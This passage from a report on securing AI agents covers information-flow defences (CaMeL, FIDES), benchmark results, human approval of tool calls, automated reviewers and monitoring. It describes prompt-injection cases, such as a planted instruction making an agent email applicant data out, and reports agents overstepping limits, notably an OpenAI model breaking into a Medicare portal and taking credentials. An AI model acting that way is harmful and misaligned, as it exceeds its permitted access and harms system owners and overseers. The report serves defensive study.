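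This guarantee holds even if the quarantined model follows an injection and nobody recognises the attacker's wording. It assumes that the request and the tool descriptions contain no text from an attacker, that the interpreter tracks every value correctly, and that the policies match what the firm wants to allow.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found two errors in CaMeL's tracking. The first involves code that doesn't run. Suppose a program sets a variable to "rich" and then changes it if a customer's balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips the change, and CaMeL never marks the variable as secret, although its value now reveals something about the balance. The program can then send an email that depends on the variable.

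The second error is in the ordinary Python code around the interpreter, where a loop retries a program after a policy has blocked it. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so an attacker who can observe many retries could work out the secret one bit at a time.

Neither error gives an attacker an easy way to exploit the mail assistant, because the attacker would have to get suitable code into a program that the privileged model writes without seeing untrusted text. But the errors do show that CaMeL's guarantee on secrets isn't a mathematical proof. Debenedetti and colleagues called formalising it a "crucial direction" for further work.

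The assumption about trusted requests can fail when agents give each other work. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL, and told it to send a colleague a summary of all job applicants on Slack. They hid an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address. The first agent fetched the records and the second summarised them, both following their original plans. The second put the summary into its request to the third, which handled messages. The third agent's planning model treated the whole request as trusted, including the injected instruction, and added a step to email the attacker.

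Their solution, multi-CaMeL, sends trusted instructions and untrusted values through separate channels. In their multi-agent version of the AgentDojo benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The failure was rare in that test, but a firm that splits its mail assistant into a reading agent and a refund agent would still need to keep the two channels separate.

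### How many tasks CaMeL still completes

AgentDojo, the benchmark behind many of these results, simulates four settings: an office workspace, a travel agency, a bank and the messaging service Slack. It has 97 ordinary tasks, such as scheduling a payment. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) reports that it also has 36 attack goals. The tester pairs each task with the attack goals for the same setting and plants the injection in data that the agent reads. Software then checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal.

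Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *RATION*, compared CaMeL with other defences, using the model GPT-4.1. They also ran AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with open-ended tasks in which the agent has to adjust its plan to what it finds. Tasks completed are for runs without an attack:

| Defence | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDojo: attack success | AgentDyn: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attack success |
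|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0% | 62.5% | 68.3% | 53.7% |
| CaMeL | 42.5% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Twin Agent | 51.4% | 0.7% | 13.3% | 0.3% |
| Progent | 80.9% | 7.1% | 6.7% | 2.2% |
| DRIFT | 73.1% | 9.2% | 36.7% | 5.4% |
| RATION | 83.6% | 0.0% | 63.3% | 1.4% |

CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks on AgentDojo but completed half as many tasks as the undefended agent, and it completed no tasks on AgentDyn. Like CaMeL, Twin Agent, a 2026 design, keeps untrusted text away from the model that has access to the tools. It did slightly better on both benchmarks. Progent and DRIFT restrict tools or check each tool call against a policy.

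RATION has the best combination of results, but most of its authors work at Perplexity, the AI company that developed it. It extracts limits from the user's request, such as a permitted recipient, and compares the agent's activity with earlier runs of similar tasks. It doesn't separate the models. When Du and colleagues optimised attacks against RATION in the telecoms part of a third benchmark, DTap, the attack success rate rose from 6.4% to 15.7%. Most of the successful attacks altered tool descriptions, and the rate fell to 1.2% once the system restored the original descriptions.

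CaMeL did much worse on the whole of DTap, where an automated attacker writes the injections. Attacks succeeded 28.4% of the time, against 38.7% with no defence. One possible explanation is that many of these attacks only need a false value or altered text in a call the plan already contains, which control-flow integrity doesn't prevent. Whatever the reason, a firm shouldn't expect CaMeL's near-zero attack success rate on AgentDojo to hold everywhere.

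*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports a similar trade-off on newly written attack cases. Attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time with no defence, 2.5% with CaMeL and 7.5% with PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and remove injected text. CaMeL completed 27.5% of the tasks and PromptArmor 90%. Every percentage is a multiple of 2.5, so there may have been only 40 cases, with one successful attack against CaMeL and three against PromptArmor. Attacks on PromptArmor could succeed more often if the attacker adapts to it, as happened with the filters that Nasr and colleagues tested.

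### Information-flow control

CaMeL's record of where values come from is a form of information-flow control, a technique that attaches labels to data and uses them to decide where the data may go. An integrity label indicates whether an outsider could have altered a value, and a confidentiality label specifies who may read it. When software combines two values, the result gets the stricter label of each kind, so anything derived from untrusted text stays untrusted.

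The confidentiality labels would have stopped the leaked address in the mail assistant even if one model had read everything. The attacker's message has the readers {firm, attacker}, and the other customer's record has the readers {firm, customer}. Only someone who may read both can read a reply based on both:

{firm, attacker} ∩ {firm, customer} = {firm}

The attacker isn't in this set, so the policy blocks the reply. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example with no attacker, in which an assistant answers the emails in Alex's inbox. Priya has sent Alex confidential sales figures, and Marco has asked about them. Only Alex is permitted to read a reply that draws on both emails, so the assistant can't send it to Marco on its own.

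If the firm applies labels strictly, an ordinary agent becomes nearly useless. After the agent reads one customer's email, everything it writes counts as untrusted, and it can no longer pay a refund. FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, avoids this by storing untrusted values under names, as in the Dual LLM pattern. It hides a value from the model only if the value's label is stricter than that of the text the model has already seen, so the model can still read harmless results.

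FIDES can also account for how much information an answer can carry. A yes or no carries one bit, and a choice among eight categories carries three, because 2^3 = 8. Free text has no such limit. A policy can therefore let an agent act on a yes or no from an untrusted email while forbidding it to act on a sentence from the same email. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their AgentDojo test, so their results don't show how well it works.

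They ran FIDES with GPT-4o against a basic agent, which reads everything. With no policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, they counted none against either. The checks had very different effects on ordinary work:

| Setting | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent, checks | FIDES, checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
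| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than the basic agent with checks, which is the percentage-point difference between the averages of the last two columns (50% and 42%). The basic agent without checks averages 84%, so a firm that adds FIDES to an unprotected agent should expect its task completion rate to fall by about 34 percentage points. A stronger model reduces the loss. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, up from 41%.

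Two decisions by Costa and colleagues helped produce the count of zero successful attacks. They labelled a data field as untrusted if some AgentDojo attack used it, but a real firm doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will choose. They also reviewed by hand the attacks that AgentDojo scored as successful, and discounted all three against FIDES with checks. Across all the agents they tested, the discounted cases included attacks that the policy had already blocked, messages that the policy allowed, and text that an attacker had altered without changing the agent's actions.

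The most rigorous successor is the system from Garby and colleagues, who wrote a small programming language for agents and checked their proofs about it by computer. They proved noninterference, which roughly means that untrusted data can't change the probability of any outcome that the labels protect, except by stopping the program from finishing. The proof covers agents that write and run their own code.

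With its own checks on, the new agent completed about as many of AgentDojo's banking tasks as CaMeL does with its policy checks off. Turning CaMeL's checks on halves the number of tasks CaMeL completes. Attacks against the new agent succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. A proof that the software enforces its labels and exceptions can't rule out every harmful action, because a person may have chosen the wrong labels or exceptions.

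### False values and misleading summaries

Like permission limits, control-flow integrity doesn't stop a false damage claim. The quarantined model returns "yes" and the program refunds the order.

The interpreter can't detect that "yes" is false, but it records that the answer came from the customer. The firm can base a policy on the source, such as accepting the customer's word for refunds up to 20 euros and requiring a warehouse record for anything larger. An agent that reads everything in one sequence can't apply such a rule reliably, because it has no record of which text led it to conclude that the lamp was broken.

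Summaries are harder to protect. Costa and colleagues describe an assistant that summarises three emails and sends the result to a colleague. One email contains an instruction for the quarantined model to write an empty summary. The assistant calls the right tool and sends the message to the right person, but the summary is empty. A stricter policy could also require the message text to be trusted, but then the assistant couldn't send any summary of emails from outsiders.

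For the version of the mail assistant that only shows summaries to staff, the main remaining attack is to manipulate a summary. A customer could hide an instruction in a message telling the assistant to describe a fraudulent claim as "damage confirmed by warehouse". The map-reduce pattern at least keeps each message from altering the summaries of others. The firm can also take the warehouse status directly from its own records and show it beside the summary.

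These designs also do little to prevent tool misuse when there is no attacker, because a plan based on a trusted request can still be bad. In the gym case, the request came from the user, so a CaMeL agent might have written the cancellation into its program. Du and colleagues tested what agents do when a web page the user asked for doesn't exist and none of the text they read is malicious. With no defence, 83.3% of runs included something unsafe, such as probing other addresses on the site. With Twin Agent, 58.3% still did.

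### When the next step depends on the message

A plan written in advance works best when the steps don't depend on the text the agent reads, as in "Send my three latest emails to a colleague". If the task is "Do what the landlord's letter asks", the agent can't choose a tool until it has read the letter. Costa and colleagues found that the right sequence of actions depended on the data in 5% of AgentDojo's workspace tasks and 10% of its travel tasks, but in about 43% of its Slack tasks and 44% of its banking tasks. CaMeL's failure on AgentDyn suggests how badly a fixed plan can perform when the right actions depend on the data in nearly every task.

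Customer mail has the same problem, but it is less severe because most messages ask for one of a few things. The firm could have the quarantined model sort each message into a category, such as damage, late parcel, change of address or "other", and give the program a branch for each, with "other" going to a clerk. A customer who wants the replacement lamp sent to her neighbour and also asks which bulb it takes will probably have to wait for the clerk.

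An attacker can choose the category, so every branch has to be safe for an attacker to trigger. Sending a tracking link to the verified sender is safe, but changing a delivery address is safe only if the customer has logged in.

With a fixed instruction and fixed branches, the privileged model would write much the same program for every message. An employee could check that program once and reuse it, so daily operation would no longer need the privileged model. The result is close to the web form with fixed steps, except that a language model reads the messages. This suits the shop's refunds well, but it would be a poor replacement for an agent bought to handle tasks its users couldn't foresee.

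### Policies that are wrong or too loose

Someone has to write the labels and policies, and the software enforces a mistaken policy as strictly as a correct one. If the firm forgets to require that an order belong to the sender, the refund program will refund any order whose number appears in a message. According to Willison, Debenedetti and colleagues list the work of writing and maintaining policies among CaMeL's limits. Willison has worked on application security for two decades and admits that he still hasn't fully mastered the permission system of Amazon's cloud service. He is nervous about any design that asks ordinary users to think about security policies.

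Default settings can make a policy too loose without anyone intending it. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) warns that its version of FIDES treats data from an unlabeled tool as trusted and public. If the shop forgot to label its order system, a customer's delivery note could reach the privileged model as trusted text, and the agent could send customers' addresses to anyone.

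Coarse labels cause similar errors. GitHub's MCP server labels files and issues from private repositories as trusted, on the assumption that outsiders can't write there. That assumption would be wrong for a shop that copies customers' complaints into a private repository for its programmers to investigate.

Overly strict policies also cause problems. In Microsoft's version, once untrusted text has entered the model's context, everything that follows in the same run counts as untrusted unless the developer removes that text. Developers can have blocked calls sent to a person for approval, but frequent requests could lead a tired employee to approve all of them, or the developer to loosen the policy.

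### What is in use now

The claim that no mainstream agent product had adopted these designs by mid-2026 is slightly too strong. Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub had put them into widely available software by then, though only as features that someone has to switch on:

- Microsoft added FIDES to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents, in May 2026. Developers get labels, policy checks and a quarantined model by changing the agent's configuration. Microsoft marks the feature as experimental.
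- GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs on the command line, has an experimental setting for information-flow control. It enforces policies for selected tools from GitHub's own MCP server and doesn't yet support other servers.
- GitHub's MCP server can attach labels to its results if the developer requests them.

Microsoft also says that GitHub's agentic workflows, which run agents on code repositories, use similar labels to enforce information-flow control. The claim is therefore more accurate if it means protection that ordinary users get by default. Microsoft believes most agents in production still rely on a defensive prompt or a hand-written allow-list, but it gives no figures and is promoting an alternative. Evidence from one company also can't establish this for the whole market.

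The preparation required may explain part of the delay. To connect a new MCP server through Microsoft's published gateway, a developer has to specify the format of each tool's results, write a function that passes labels from inputs to outputs, and write or choose a policy for the tool. The shop would have to do this for its order lookup, refund and reply tools, and repeat some of it whenever one of them changed. It would also need separate labels for fields in the same order record, since the shop sets the price but the customer writes the delivery note.

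## Asking a person to confirm sensitive actions

When permissions and labels aren't enough to determine whether a tool call is legitimate, most designs ask a person to decide. Meta's Rule of Two and Microsoft's version of FIDES both fall back on human approval. This reduces the risk only if the person rejects harmful calls, and in the largest experiment so far, most people approved them.

### What counts as confirmation

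Confirmation means that a person decides before the program acts. If the mail assistant requests a refund of 45 euros, the payment system waits until a clerk clicks "approve" or "reject". The customer can't confirm the refund, because the customer may be the attacker.

Three other ways of involving a person are easy to confuse with confirmation:

- **Taking over** means that the person changes the action or supplies missing information. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Amazon's Bedrock Agents product separates "user confirmation" from "return of control", in which the operator can modify an action before it runs. A clerk who lowers the refund to 20 euros has taken over.
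- **Reviewing afterwards** means checking finished work. The 17 developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) gave their agents fairly small tasks, which made this easier. A developer can still correct a bad line of code, but the shop can't recall an email.
- **Approving a plan in advance** means agreeing to a list of steps before the agent starts. A clerk could approve the refund program once, but would not see which orders it later refunds.

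### Five conditions for a useful approval step

Confirmation prevents a harmful action only if all of these hold:

1. The dangerous action triggers a request.
2. The request shows what will really happen.
3. The person can judge it.
4. The person has time and a reason to do so.
5. A refusal stops the action.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) gives a similar list of conditions: a boundary to the agent's authority, a checkpoint that depends on risk, an independent basis for judgement and the power to stop the action. A fifth condition is that reviewers have the time and motive to review properly, because they get tired. One weak condition is enough to make confirmation ineffective, and small weaknesses add up. If each of the five conditions held 90% of the time, independently of the others, confirmation would work only 59% of the time (0.9^5).

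If the firm requires approval only for refunds, an injected instruction to email someone's address won't trigger a request for approval. A clerk can also turn off future requests by clicking "always allow". ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that attackers can exploit such a stale "allow" decision.

**Showing what will happen.** The approval screen should show the recipient, the amount and the full text directly from the tool call, because a summary such as "reply about delivery" could leave out the address in the reply. Even the exact text can mislead the approver or explain little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and found uninformative approval requests in 31 of them. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains.

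The person confirming an action needs enough information to judge it. For example, a clerk confirming a refund for a lamp reported broken can compare the refund with the order, but can't tell whether the lamp broke without a photo or a warehouse record.

A person needs time and a reason to check each action carefully. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that users must supervise the agent while pursuing their own goal. A clerk who answers the phone while approving 200 replies a day has the same problem. If the firm also judges clerks by how fast they clear the queue, it gives them a reason to approve everything.

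When an agent requests a refund, the payment system must hold it until a clerk approves it, and the approval should cover only that order and that amount. If the program only passes the clerk's refusal of a 45-euro refund back to the model, the model may request three 15-euro refunds instead.

### A leak spread over three replies

Suppose an attacker pretends to be a customer and writes to the shop about her order. On Monday he asks which town the parcel went to, and the assistant proposes the answer "Lübeck". On Tuesday he asks for the street, and on Wednesday for the house number. Each reply answers an ordinary delivery question, and three different clerks may approve them, but together the replies give him her address.

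The clerks see the exact text of each reply, but they don't see that the order belongs to someone else or that earlier replies supplied the rest of the address. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) calls this a cumulative authorisation failure. In its example, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. An injected instruction makes the agent copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor, and nothing in that request looks wrong.

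They tested how much a better approval screen helps. Eighty unpaid volunteers each judged 12 proposed actions, half of them harmful, using one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Harmful actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's restrictions and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
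| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Rearranging the facts may have helped further, but after statistical adjustment the effect could be anything from 19.7 percentage points fewer harmful approvals to 3.8 points more. For violations that depended on a link across several steps, such as the leaked address, people did equally badly with the two most detailed screens, approving 7 of 30 harmful actions on each.

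The firm could add a warning to the screen when a reply uses the record of a customer other than the verified sender. But if software can detect that, it can block the reply without asking anyone. Hossain and colleagues also tested automatic blocking, using a program that tracks which data went into each file. With one agent, harmful actions took place in 6 of 120 runs instead of 52, and the agent completed 100 legitimate tasks instead of 104. The tracking program needs a complete record of the agent's actions. When part of that record was missing and the program blocked everything it couldn't check, the agent completed only 77% of legitimate tasks.

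### How approval becomes a habit

Security researchers studied this problem long before AI agents existed. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2010 field experiment by Böhme and Köpsell, in which people accepted consent dialogs without weighing them when the dialogs resembled familiar boilerplate. In 2012, Felt and colleagues found that few Android users paid attention to, or understood, the permissions an app requested at installation. More encouragingly, Akhawe and Felt's 2013 study of browser warnings found that a warning's design greatly affects whether it works.

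Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" describes how machines take over routine work and leave people to supervise it, without the practice they need to step in when something fails. Later studies found that people monitor reliable systems less closely and tend to defer to their recommendations, which researchers call automation bias.

The best figures for AI agents come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which used to ask by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. A perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But the same users rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans. They seem to think harder about plans, although a plan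 also gives them more to disagree with.

Many users stop reviewing individual actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. By the summer, 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

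Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, so some of those who had switched from approving each step to automatic approval were still watching and stepping in. Others turned it on to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session. Automatic approval was a factor in 80 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*.

### How many dangerous actions people catch

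To find out whether people reject dangerous requests, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 testers for coding sessions. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The testers knew someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured.

The testers rejected the dangerous command 13.6% of the time. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). The testers caught only six that the reviewer let through, so using both would have raised the total to 943 (89.6%).

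In the earlier made-up example, the approval step stopped 90 of 100 wrongful refunds, which now looks optimistic. At the testers' rate, it would stop about 14. But there are good reasons not to apply that rate directly to the shop. The testers worked in an artificial environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, and Anthropic was arguing for its automated reviewer. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers rejected 45% of harmful actions even with the most basic screen, probably because judging requests was their whole task and half the requests were harmful.

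Clerks understand refunds, but they will see harmful requests much less often than the volunteers did. The firm could measure how often its clerks reject wrongful refunds by occasionally adding a fake one to the queue.

It shouldn't rely on how careful the clerks feel or look. For *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues recorded the clicks, gaze and pulse of 36 people as they completed programming tasks with a coding agent. Participants readily noticed visible failures, but the agent's code sometimes contained defects that the available checks didn't reveal. Participants often missed these while remaining highly confident, and many ran general checks that could not have exposed them. The study tested review of finished code, but a clerk could also open every order, scroll through every reply and still overlook the wrong address.

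### Which actions should need approval

Asking a person to confirm every action can be less safe than asking about only a few. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues this using a model of a reviewer who tires, which it tested on scored data rather than people. Anthropic's figures allow a rough calculation. Suppose the mail assistant proposes 100 harmful calls among many thousands of harmless ones. If clerks review every call and catch 5% of the harmful ones, they stop five. If a rule selects a small number of calls that include half of the harmful ones, and less tired clerks catch 17% of those, they stop eight or nine. At these catch rates, the selective rule stops more harmful calls if it selects more than about 30% of them (5 ÷ 17).

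Three questions help with the selection. Can the firm undo the action? How much could it cost? Does anything reach an outsider? For the mail assistant, the answers might lead to these rules:

| Action | Can the firm undo it? | Possible loss | Reaches an outsider? | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the sender's own order | Nothing to undo | None | No | Run |
| Send a tracking link to the verified sender | No | Very small | Yes | Run |
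| Refund up to 20 euros | Until the next morning | Small | Yes | Run |
| Refund of 20 to 50 euros | Until the next morning | Moderate | Yes | Ask |
| Change a delivery address | Until the parcel leaves | Price of the order | Yes | Ask |
| Send a reply using another customer's record | No | Possibly severe | Yes | Block |

The last action is the most dangerous, but a clerk should not be asked to confirm it. No legitimate task requires it, so asking would only give the clerk a chance to approve it by mistake. Confirmation makes sense for actions that are sometimes right and sometimes wrong, when a person can tell which.

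The number of requests these rules produce depends on the work. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls made through its programming interface were irreversible. At that rate, an agent making 1,000 calls a day would need eight approvals a day. But the estimate relies on Claude's classification of the calls, and nearly half of them came from software development. Every email the mail assistant sends is irreversible, so a rule based on reversibility alone would require the clerks to approve all 200 replies.

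In tasks with many steps, the timing of a confirmation request also matters. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, observed that people who find an error confirm that something is wrong, look for the cause, correct it and then redo the later steps. Checking only at the end can mean redoing a lot of work, while checking after every step wastes time when nothing is wrong. The researchers built a model that places checks to minimize the expected total time. Participants finished tasks 13.5% faster on average with these checks than with a single check at the end, and 39 of the 48 preferred them.

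The study dealt with ordinary errors and measured time, so it doesn't show that checks placed this way stop attacks. For security, the check has to come before the first step that causes harm, even if a later check would save time. In the refund task, the check belongs after the assistant has identified the order and before it pays the refund.

### Fixed rules or the model's own judgement

A fixed rule can require approval based on the tool and the details of the call, for example for every refund above 20 euros. Injected text can't change such a rule, but the rule doesn't account for circumstances nobody wrote into it. A refund of 19 euros to a customer who has claimed damage on six orders in a row would go through without approval.

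The alternative is to let the model ask when it is unsure. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, which suggests that its questions are somewhat related to difficulty. About 11% of its stops were to get approval before acting. Asking when unsure helps with vague instructions, but it is a poor defence against prompt injection, because a model that follows an injected instruction may treat the harmful tool call as part of its task and never ask.

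Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, compared 21 proposed permission systems and found none that required little work from users, defined its rules formally and enforced them with the same result every time. They also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Most asked users to make frequent decisions, or let an AI reviewer decide with little explanation. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action that a permission setting covered, and they found no way to grant it in advance. In ChatGPT's agent mode, they couldn't set any permissions for the remote browser.

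The two approaches work best together. Fixed rules can define which actions always require confirmation, and the model can ask for confirmation of other actions but never skip a request that the rules require.

### The risk scores in SIEVE

*SIEVE* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combines fixed checks, a model's judgement and a score for how risky each tool is. Before the agent starts, a language model turns the user's request into a plan of expected tool calls and records where each value should come from. When the agent proposes a call, ordinary software compares it with the plan. The call runs immediately if it and all its values match.

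If the call doesn't match, or the software can't tell, SIEVE calculates a score from four numbers between 0 and 1:

score = 0.1 × relevance + 0.7 × necessity + 0.1 × source reliability + 0.1 × (1 − risk)

In SIEVE, a second language model judges how necessary a tool call is for the user's task. Each tool has a fixed risk number. SIEVE approves the call if the score is at least 0.8, blocks it at 0.5 or below, and asks the user to confirm it for scores in between.

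Suppose relevance is 0.8, necessity 0.9 and source reliability 0.5, so that these three parts add up to 0.76. With Liang and colleagues' risk numbers, the results are:

| Tool | Risk | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the inbox | 0.2 | 0.84 | Approve |
| Send a direct message | 0.3 | 0.83 | Approve |
| Send an email | 0.5 | 0.81 | Approve |
| Share a file | 0.7 | 0.79 | Ask the user |
| Send money | 1.0 | 0.76 | Ask the user |

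The ranking is sensible but has little influence, since the score differs by at most 0.09 between the safest and the most dangerous tool. If the second model rates the payment's necessity at 1.0 instead of 0.9, the score rises to 0.83 and the payment goes through without anyone being asked to confirm it. A payment that matches the original plan isn't scored.

The risk scores also don't depend on what the call contains. Sending one euro gets the same 1.0 as sending a million, and a message gets 0.3 whether it says "thank you" or gives away a home address. The mail assistant's worst leak would therefore go out through a tool with a low or medium score.

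SIEVE sends most escalations to a language model rather than a person. By default, this is the same model that runs the agent, though the designer can choose another. Only cases with scores in the middle band reach the user, and in the tests another language model played the user and saw only the original request.

On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 0.34% of the time with SIEVE, down from 11.99%, and the agent completed 87.6% of ordinary tasks. These are good results for an automated check, but they don't measure how well people would answer SIEVE's questions.

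On AgentLure, a benchmark where the right action depends on what the agent reads, 19 of 320 attacks succeeded. In all 19, the user had asked the agent to follow instructions in an outside source, such as a calendar event, and the attacker had completely replaced those instructions. In one case, the altered event told the agent to share a budget file with an outsider. Liang and colleagues note that even the user might not have recognised the genuine instruction. The mail assistant takes its tasks from outsiders' text all day, so a clerk asked to confirm its actions would often have the same difficulty, unless the firm's own records gave them something to check against.

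### Automated reviewers in place of people

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval requests with a language model that acts as the reviewer. Anthropic describes how it handles a tool call:

1. Fixed rules let through actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, and edits inside the project folder.
2. A fast check gives a yes or no on everything else and blocks when in doubt.
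3. If the fast check objects, the reviewer considers the same call again with step-by-step reasoning.
4. If it still objects, the program blocks the call and tells the agent to find a safer way. After three refusals in a row or 20 in total, a person has to decide.

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the text that tools return. Injected text in a tool's output therefore can't reach the reviewer directly, and the agent's explanations can't influence the reviewer's decision.

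In tests, this procedure wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, and 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but interpreted the user's consent too broadly. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the project's history.

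Anthropic made auto mode the default for several Claude Code plans in August 2026, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with paid testers, because users had chosen their own mode and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

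In a separate test of prompt injection, none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But without these safeguards, attacks on Anthropic's latest models had succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, which left little for the reviewer to improve.

The shop can't copy this design unchanged. If the reviewer treats a customer's email as the user's message, it will read any injected text in that email. If it sees only the shop's instructions and the proposed refund, it can't judge whether the refund is justified. The shop would also have to give it trusted facts, such as the verified sender, the order's owner and the warehouse status. Fixed rules could then handle many of the checks, and the language model would judge only the cases those rules don't cover.

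### What a person can add

People often know things that no reviewer can find in the data. Michael and Roesner give the example of a rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. The rule would block a traveller who wants to use a small specialist agency, and would share the details of a traveller who never wants them shared. Only the travellers themselves know what they want shared, and with whom. Similarly, a clerk may remember that a courier damaged a whole delivery of lamps last week, or may ring a customer whose message seems odd.

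In the gym case, asking "Cancel another member's place?" would have let Andrew decide before anyone lost a place. He might well have refused, since he later asked the agent to undo the cancellation. The request would have met all five conditions, because it would have been rare, plainly worded and about something he understood.

Confirmation also makes it clear who decided. If the firm records what the clerk saw and approved, it can explain a disputed refund to the customer and find out whether the mistake lay in the rule, what the screen showed or the clerk's judgement. *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (2025), which draws on interviews, concludes that agents produce too many events for a separate governance team to handle, and that much of the responsibility therefore has to move to the departments that use them. In the shop, that means customer service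 should approve refunds, because its staff know the returns policy.

The same record can be unfair to the clerk. Someone who approves 200 replies a day at a few seconds each will approve the harmful one too, and the firm could blame that person for a failure its own design made likely. The clerk can fairly be held responsible only if they had the facts, enough time and permission to say no.

The evidence against confirmation is strongest when requests are frequent and hard to read, as they mostly have been with coding agents. These studies didn't test a handful of clear decisions a day, so the evidence there is much weaker. Anthropic reported that its testers did badly, but it still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. For the mail assistant, a clerk is a reasonable check on a 45-euro refund or a changed delivery address, but the firm shouldn't count on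 a clerk to spot another customer's address among 200 polite replies.

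## Monitoring agents, responding to incidents and reporting them

Because clerks will approve some harmful calls by mistake, the firm also needs a way to find out what the assistant did, stop it and tell the people it harmed. "Monitoring" is often a loose name for four separate activities:

- Logging records what the agent read and did.
- Detection picks out the records that suggest something is wrong.
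- Response stops the agent and repairs what it can.
- Reporting informs people outside the firm, such as a regulator, a customer or the supplier of a faulty tool.

An organisation can log everything and still detect nothing for weeks, as happened at OpenAI in 2026.

### An OpenAI agent in an Australian government portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI model broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website with figures on Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI didn't intend to release the model and was training and evaluating it without the full safeguards of its public products. The model's task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which reproduces much of the company's account.

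OpenAI wanted the model to use published statistics. When the model had trouble finding the figure, it discovered a way to gain non-public access to the service. It then ran commands, retrieved internal files and credentials, and wrote files. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had opened anyone's medical records.

The Medicare portal incident involved no attacker, so it was tool misuse, like the gym case. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the portal was an old system with non-sensitive data and that Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor".

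Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) dates the access to the early morning of 19 June, Australian time (18 June in the US). OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, 54 days later. The records of the run had survived, but nobody had looked at them in time. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI began reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs, and the team found the access during that review.

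The Australian government hadn't noticed the breach either. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why its systems had failed to detect it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI says its current monitoring would have detected the activity and urgently called in staff, but it is easier to promise this for a known incident than for a future one.

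### What a useful log holds

A good log lets someone reconstruct a harmful tool call without running the agent again. ASD's ACSC and its partners point out that agents can act differently on identical prompts, so a second run may not reproduce the call.

Suppose the mail assistant proposes a 60-euro refund and a clerk lowers it to 45 euros. The log could contain:

| What to record | Example | What it helps to find out |
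|---|---|---|
| Content read | Message 8812 in full, with its hidden paragraph, and the order record | Whether an injection reached the model |
| Proposed call | Refund 60 euros for order 5107 | What the model tried to do |
| Executed call and result | Refund of 45 euros, paid | What harm the firm has to repair |
| Identity used | Mail assistant, acting for the sender of message 8812 | Whose rights the call relied on |
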